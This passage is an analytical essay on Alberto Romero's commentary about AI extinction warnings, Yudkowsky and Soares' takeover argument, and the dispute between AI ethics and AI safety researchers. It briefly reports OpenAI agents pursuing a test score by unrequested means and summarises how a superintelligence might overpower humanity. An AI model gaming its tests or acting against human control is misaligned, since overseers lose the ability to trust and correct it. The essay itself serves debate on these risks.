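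In *What You May Have Missed #30*, a news roundup in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero quoted mostly contrarian reactions because he thought the arguments for signing were already clear. Yann LeCun said that nobody had a credible blueprint for anything close to human-level AI, and that people would find ways to make it safe once they had one. François Chollet said that no existing model or technique could threaten humanity with extinction, however far anyone scaled it up. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepted that AI risk should be a top priority but thought extinction was only one part of it, and several AI ethics researchers objected that talk of extinction overshadowed harms already under way. LeCun's remark about blueprints has aged badly, now that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain", as Amodei puts it. LeCun's confidence about safety and Chollet's claim about extinction are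 much harder to test.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that nobody was forcing Google and OpenAI to build AI, so they would stop if they believed in the threat. Romero's post on the pause letter contains a good reply. If people regularly see a danger coming and go ahead anyway, going ahead is only weak evidence that they don't believe in it.

Romero ended by questioning how much AI researchers know about AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, or about its dangers. Physicists could predict what an atomic bomb would do because they had centuries of theory to draw on. He suspected that the signatories sincerely saw themselves as the new Manhattan Project scientists, with a duty to warn the world, and wondered whether this was "self-responsibility" or "self-importance".

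He had made the same comparison himself a few months earlier. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because he first compared how people behave and later compared how much they know. He had also said in the earlier post that the two technologies don't carry exactly the same risks. But his later point about knowledge weakens his earlier one about behavior. The bomb shows human arrogance because the physicists *knew*. If AI researchers are only guessing, a company that ignores them may be reckless, but it isn't ignoring the sort of knowledge the physicists had.

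The physicists didn't begin with that knowledge either. Szilard later recalled that in early 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. AI researchers in 2023 were arguably closer to Fermi's position in 1939 than to Oppenheimer's in 1945, but they had good reason to worry even at that early stage.

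None of this depends on whether the signatories were being responsible or self-important, since self-important people can still be right. Romero guessed then that they were sincere, but by the end of 2025 he was advising readers to assume that such warnings are self-serving.

### Yudkowsky

Romero has shown less respect for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known doomer. He linked to Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down" in the post on the pause letter, describing it as a "more extreme take". He wrote in the post on Hinton that Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for much longer than Hinton but was "not an AI expert" and was definitely less respected. He did allow that Yudkowsky might be right, and wrote that if the most pessimistic people are correct, humanity may not get a second chance. He doubted this would happen but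 said his belief didn't matter. He could have developed this point further, because people who learn only from their mistakes can't learn from one that kills them.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make their argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises it fairly. They argue that companies "grow" AI more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to see what it will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program tries to win, but developers can't reliably choose those goals. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and it produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence would probably end up with similarly strange aims, see little use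 in keeping people around, and defeat them if they resisted. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

Kraus doubts several of these steps. Evolution had no engineers who could stop, run tests and make changes. AI might help researchers solve alignment, other AI systems might help contain a rogue one, and smaller disasters might alarm governments in time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone don't tell you how a stronger one will behave. Kraus replies that their argument depends on a sharp jump between the two, which they haven't shown. He thinks Yudkowsky was far too confident in putting a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. But he also warns that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

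The OpenAI breach partly supports both sides. OpenAI's agents pursued a test score by means that nobody had asked for, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But people noticed, OpenAI paused its training and politicians heard calls for a slowdown, the sort of response Kraus thinks the book underrates.

Credentials don't settle the argument. Someone who has built neural networks is better placed to judge how training shapes a system's goals, but not obviously whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity or how governments would react. The most eminent experts also disagree with each other. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, but LeCun rejected the statement that the other two signed. Romero's rule was not to dismiss people who have spent much of their careers on a danger, and Yudkowsky is clearly one of them.

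### Violence

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. In his response, *AI Will Be Met With Violence*, Romero condemns the attack without reservation and compares it to the killing of William Horsfall, an English mill owner whom a machine-breaker shot in 1812. He fears such attacks will become more common if people come to feel they have no place in the future, whether because AI has taken their jobs or because they think it will kill them.

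Romero writes that the violence so far has been "tied mostly" to AI safety movements, but his examples give this little support. In one, someone shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house thirteen times and left a message against data centres. In another, a man whom Romero describes only as an anti-AI activist threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices.

Romero also says that "some have argued" for bombing data centres to stop a rogue superintelligence. He names nobody, but he probably means Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Because Romero's essay is about firebombs and gunmen, readers could easily mistake the proposal for a call to private violence.

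Romero directs much of his anger at AI executives, who keep announcing that their products will put people out of work and then tell everyone to be careful. He thinks this makes them "look like psychopaths", and he is probably right about how it sounds to someone who fears for their job. But if executives took his advice, they might say less about the harm they expect, and the public would have less warning of it.

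## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

In 2023 Romero complained that AI ethics researchers, some of the harshest critics of AI executives, had lost their audience by insisting that ChatGPT wasn't much good, though he thought they were right about most of what mattered. In 2026 he made a similar complaint about the executives, saying that they alienate the people they need to win over.

The ethicists were also in a long argument with AI safety researchers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists each side's criticisms of the other. Ethicists accuse safety researchers of overrating the technology, inventing probabilities of catastrophe, and drawing money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. They also say that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Safety researchers reply that ethicists dismiss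 the danger of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of arguments, and that dealing only with today's harms could be futile if a much larger disaster is coming.

The extinction statement of May 2023 drew criticism from the ethicists' side. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the real harms that corporations do in AI's name, "not abt Skynet", the murderous AI of the Terminator films. A later article in Scientific American accused AI companies of using existential risk to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

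Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to one disagreement. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, whereas ethicists think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Whether safety work is a distraction depends heavily on who is right. If the chance is negligible, money spent on preventing uncontrollable AI is mostly wasted, but if it is 10%, the work is hard to dismiss as a distraction.

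### Romero's advice to the ethicists

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, from May 2023, Romero mostly leaves that disagreement alone and criticises how the ethicists communicate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The ethicists' goals are good. They want to stop AI from making the world more unequal, and almost nobody else is challenging the big technology companies.
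2. They want people to hold companies and executives responsible for AI's harms. To do that, they have to dispel the idea that AI has a mind of its own, and the easiest way was to ridicule what it could do.
3. Once ChatGPT was out, anyone could try it and see that the ridicule was wrong.
4. People then stopped listening to the ethicists' sound criticisms too, such as those about biased systems, data taken without consent and companies that answer to nobody.
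5. The ethicists should therefore stop attacking AI's performance and "intelligence" and concentrate on those criticisms.

Romero's strongest support comes from Kristian Lum, a University of Chicago professor involved in FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI. Lum wrote on Twitter that language models certainly posed an existential risk to her own field's credibility if it kept pushing the "snake oil narrative" about them. She agreed that the models make stupid mistakes and invent things. But she thought it absurd to deny that they were powerful, and argued that their power made research into their harms more urgent.

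Lum's warning is serious because she had no reason to want her own field to look bad. But she warned that the field might lose credibility, while Romero writes as if it already had. He has little evidence for that beyond his impressions of the debate online, and the criticisms he wanted to rescue have done fairly well since. The European Union adopted a law in 2024 that treats AI used in hiring and policing as high-risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Ethicists can't take all the credit, especially for the settlement, since authors and their lawyers brought that case. Still, rude comments about ChatGPT hadn't stopped the public and the courts from caring about bias and data.

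Romero also found the leading AI ethicists so hostile to anyone who disagreed with them that he had become hesitant to quote them, though he did not name any. A sympathetic reader, commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge (2023), suggested that one reason for the hostility might be the frustration of being fired by Google as an AI ethicist and then hearing its chief executive call for AI ethicists.

Tafani argues in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* that technology giants promote a tame "AI ethics" of their own and pay for friendly research, as tobacco companies once did. If so, an ethicist who avoids offending anyone may be useful to them. That is a reason to be blunt about companies, but Romero was mainly asking ethicists to be fair about the technology and civil to people who disagree with them.

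### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous in a 2021 paper. They meant that a language model strings words together according to how those words tend to combine in its training data, without reference to their meaning. Romero thought the paper made important points that remained true. But he could no longer use the phrase, because people had turned it into a way of saying that AI wasn't making progress.

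He calls it a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for a statement that is trivially true in one sense and false in a more interesting one. His example is that a human being is a bunch of atoms, which is true but leaves out nearly everything about being human. Similarly, ChatGPT does produce text by probability. The more interesting claim is that it does *nothing more*, and Romero agrees with Lum that anyone with a smartphone and ten minutes could prove this false.

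Ten minutes with ChatGPT can show that it is useful, which refutes the claim that it is snake oil, but can't show that it understands anything, which Bender and her colleagues denied in their 2021 paper. They had also warned that people would read meaning into fluent text, so they would expect a short trial to impress people. Romero has a good answer to someone who calls ChatGPT worthless, but he treats it as an answer to Bender too.

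He also seems unsure whether the ethicists are wrong. He calls their claim easy to falsify, but then advises them to drop it "even if you're mostly right", because nobody can win against the experience of millions of users. That may be sound publicity advice, but it is odd to give it to researchers, whose job includes telling people things their own experience doesn't show them.

Besides Lum and her supporters, the only person Romero names as an exception is Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, whom he considers a role model. Mitchell co-wrote the parrot paper under the joke name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". This supports his view that the slogan caused the trouble, not the research, but it also makes "AI ethicists" too broad a target. He wrote that ethicists had not once tried to popularise a comparison that reflected how useful people found these products. Yet Arvind Narayanan,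 who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, built a ChatGPT voice interface for his toddler, according to Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*.

In a later post in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero asks why the ethicists have gone quiet. The post is undated but probably from 2023 or 2024, since he treats GPT-4 as the peak of progress. He jokes that people used to win arguments about future models by shouting "PARROT" until the other side gave up, while OpenAI got on with building them. He suggests several reasons, including that journalists had lost interest or that he was in a different echo chamber. His main explanation is that the ethicists had joined all their arguments against AI into one long chain, whose weak link was the claim that ChatGPT wasn't very good.

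This reasoning is logically flawed, because a company can take people's writing without consent whether its chatbot is brilliant or useless. It makes more sense as a description of how speakers lose credibility, since people who catch a speaker in one obvious mistake often discount the rest of what they say. The silence may have been only Romero's impression, and it didn't last. In May 2026 the sociologist Alex Hanna was still attacking claims of existential risk on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Bender, and described Hinton, Bengio and others as "lost in the sauce".

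One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge objected that AI ethics is a bet that AI can help people flourish if they use it properly, not a bet against AI. Someone, apparently Romero, replied that he had nothing against AI ethics in principle, only against how some of its most vocal members went about it, which is a much smaller complaint than his headline suggests.

### How much performance matters

Romero argued that ridiculing AI's abilities had backfired once the systems improved, and they have improved greatly since. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, without hints, 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from experts in different areas. Solving them requires applying known techniques to new cases, and a world expert would typically need about a day or less for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs,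 solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions.

One of these problems is a good test of the parrot idea. It resembled a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime but asked about four dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the published formulas unchanged and got it wrong, which is roughly what one would expect of a parrot. Astra got it right. Astra also corrects the experts, so "it only repeats what it has read" is a poor description of it. Memory still helps a great deal, since Astra solved 46 problems even without web search, and Chandra and colleagues think the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

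These were all calculations with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues found that agents were much worse at choosing interesting problems, though they base this on experience rather than the test. They also worry that physicists can no longer give such calculations to beginners as first research projects, and that harder problems will favour institutions with more money. Both concerns are about who gains and loses from AI, and they arise because the agents are so good, as Lum would have expected.

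Even so, ethicists have a strong reason to reject Romero's advice. Whether a system harms people often depends on how it fails. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photo to an image of the thief. It would be hard to explain what was wrong with the arrest without saying that the software performed badly. In Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms, with Chris Gilliard* (2022), Gilliard argues that such failures fall hardest on the most vulnerable people. Romero tells ethicists to keep talking about discrimination and harmful deployment, but many of those complaints are about performance.

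Ethicists can exaggerate too. Tafani writes that machine learning can't predict a person's future actions any better than astrology. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that it was right about 65% of the time. That is better than astrology but no better than the untrained people they compared it with, which still seems a serious criticism of the program.

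Better models won't necessarily solve this. In *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, Stiefel points out that a model's shortcomings are especially dangerous when the public doesn't understand them, and people may check less carefully once a system is nearly always right. Lum had a better rule than Romero. She wanted her colleagues to stop debunking language models in general but keep debunking particular uses where the facts justified it.

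### Two fields, but not two camps

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller have since measured how far apart the two communities are by studying who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

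The gap is real but not enormous. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still about 53% when they shuffled the ethics and safety labels, so most of this fragility comes from the shape of the network, not from the split between ethics and safety.

Their table of authors fits less well with the idea of two camps. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% used only safety keywords, 22% used only ethics keywords, and 51% used both. It would be wrong to assign all of these researchers to a side, but the mixed group can't be assumed to be working to connect the two fields, because a single stray keyword can put someone in it.

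In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers sorted the papers by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. Ethics papers dealt much more with injustice, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, while safety papers dealt more with catastrophic risk and with monitoring a model's reasoning. Both fields worked on opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse.

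The abstracts have also become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose sound the same. Their method can't show whether there are two camps, because they divided the papers into two groups before they began.

Neither study measured opinions, and researchers can work separately without being hostile to each other. Most of these thousands of researchers probably had no part in the fights Romero saw on Twitter. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps are a false binary that could become real if enough people believe in it. They recommend that people publicly acknowledge when the other side has a point. One of their examples is an ethicist admitting that not all the recent hype is snake oil, as Lum did.

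Romero doesn't fit either camp. In The Algorithmic Bridge, he writes that as a white man in the EU he belongs to the group that AI discriminates against least, so he leans towards problems that could affect everyone. He means misinformation and damage to creative work, and explicitly excludes the fear that AI will kill humanity. He adds that for some people bias and underpaid labour are as existential as the dangers Hinton and Yudkowsky warn about, "and actually real".

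Romero is right that misinformation could reach more people than a biased hiring program, but losing a job or going to jail is far more serious than reading a false story, so the number of people affected isn't enough to decide which problem is worse. The problems he wants to prioritize are also much closer to the ethicists' than to the safety researchers'. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list misinformation as one of the six main kinds of risk in ethics research, and Romero himself had praised the ethicists for raising the unpaid use of creators' work.

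About two weeks after saying he was hesitant to quote the leading ethicists, Romero quoted several of them in his roundup on the extinction statement. Their remarks about ChatGPT had evidently not ruined their credibility with him, at least on a subject where he thought they had something to say.
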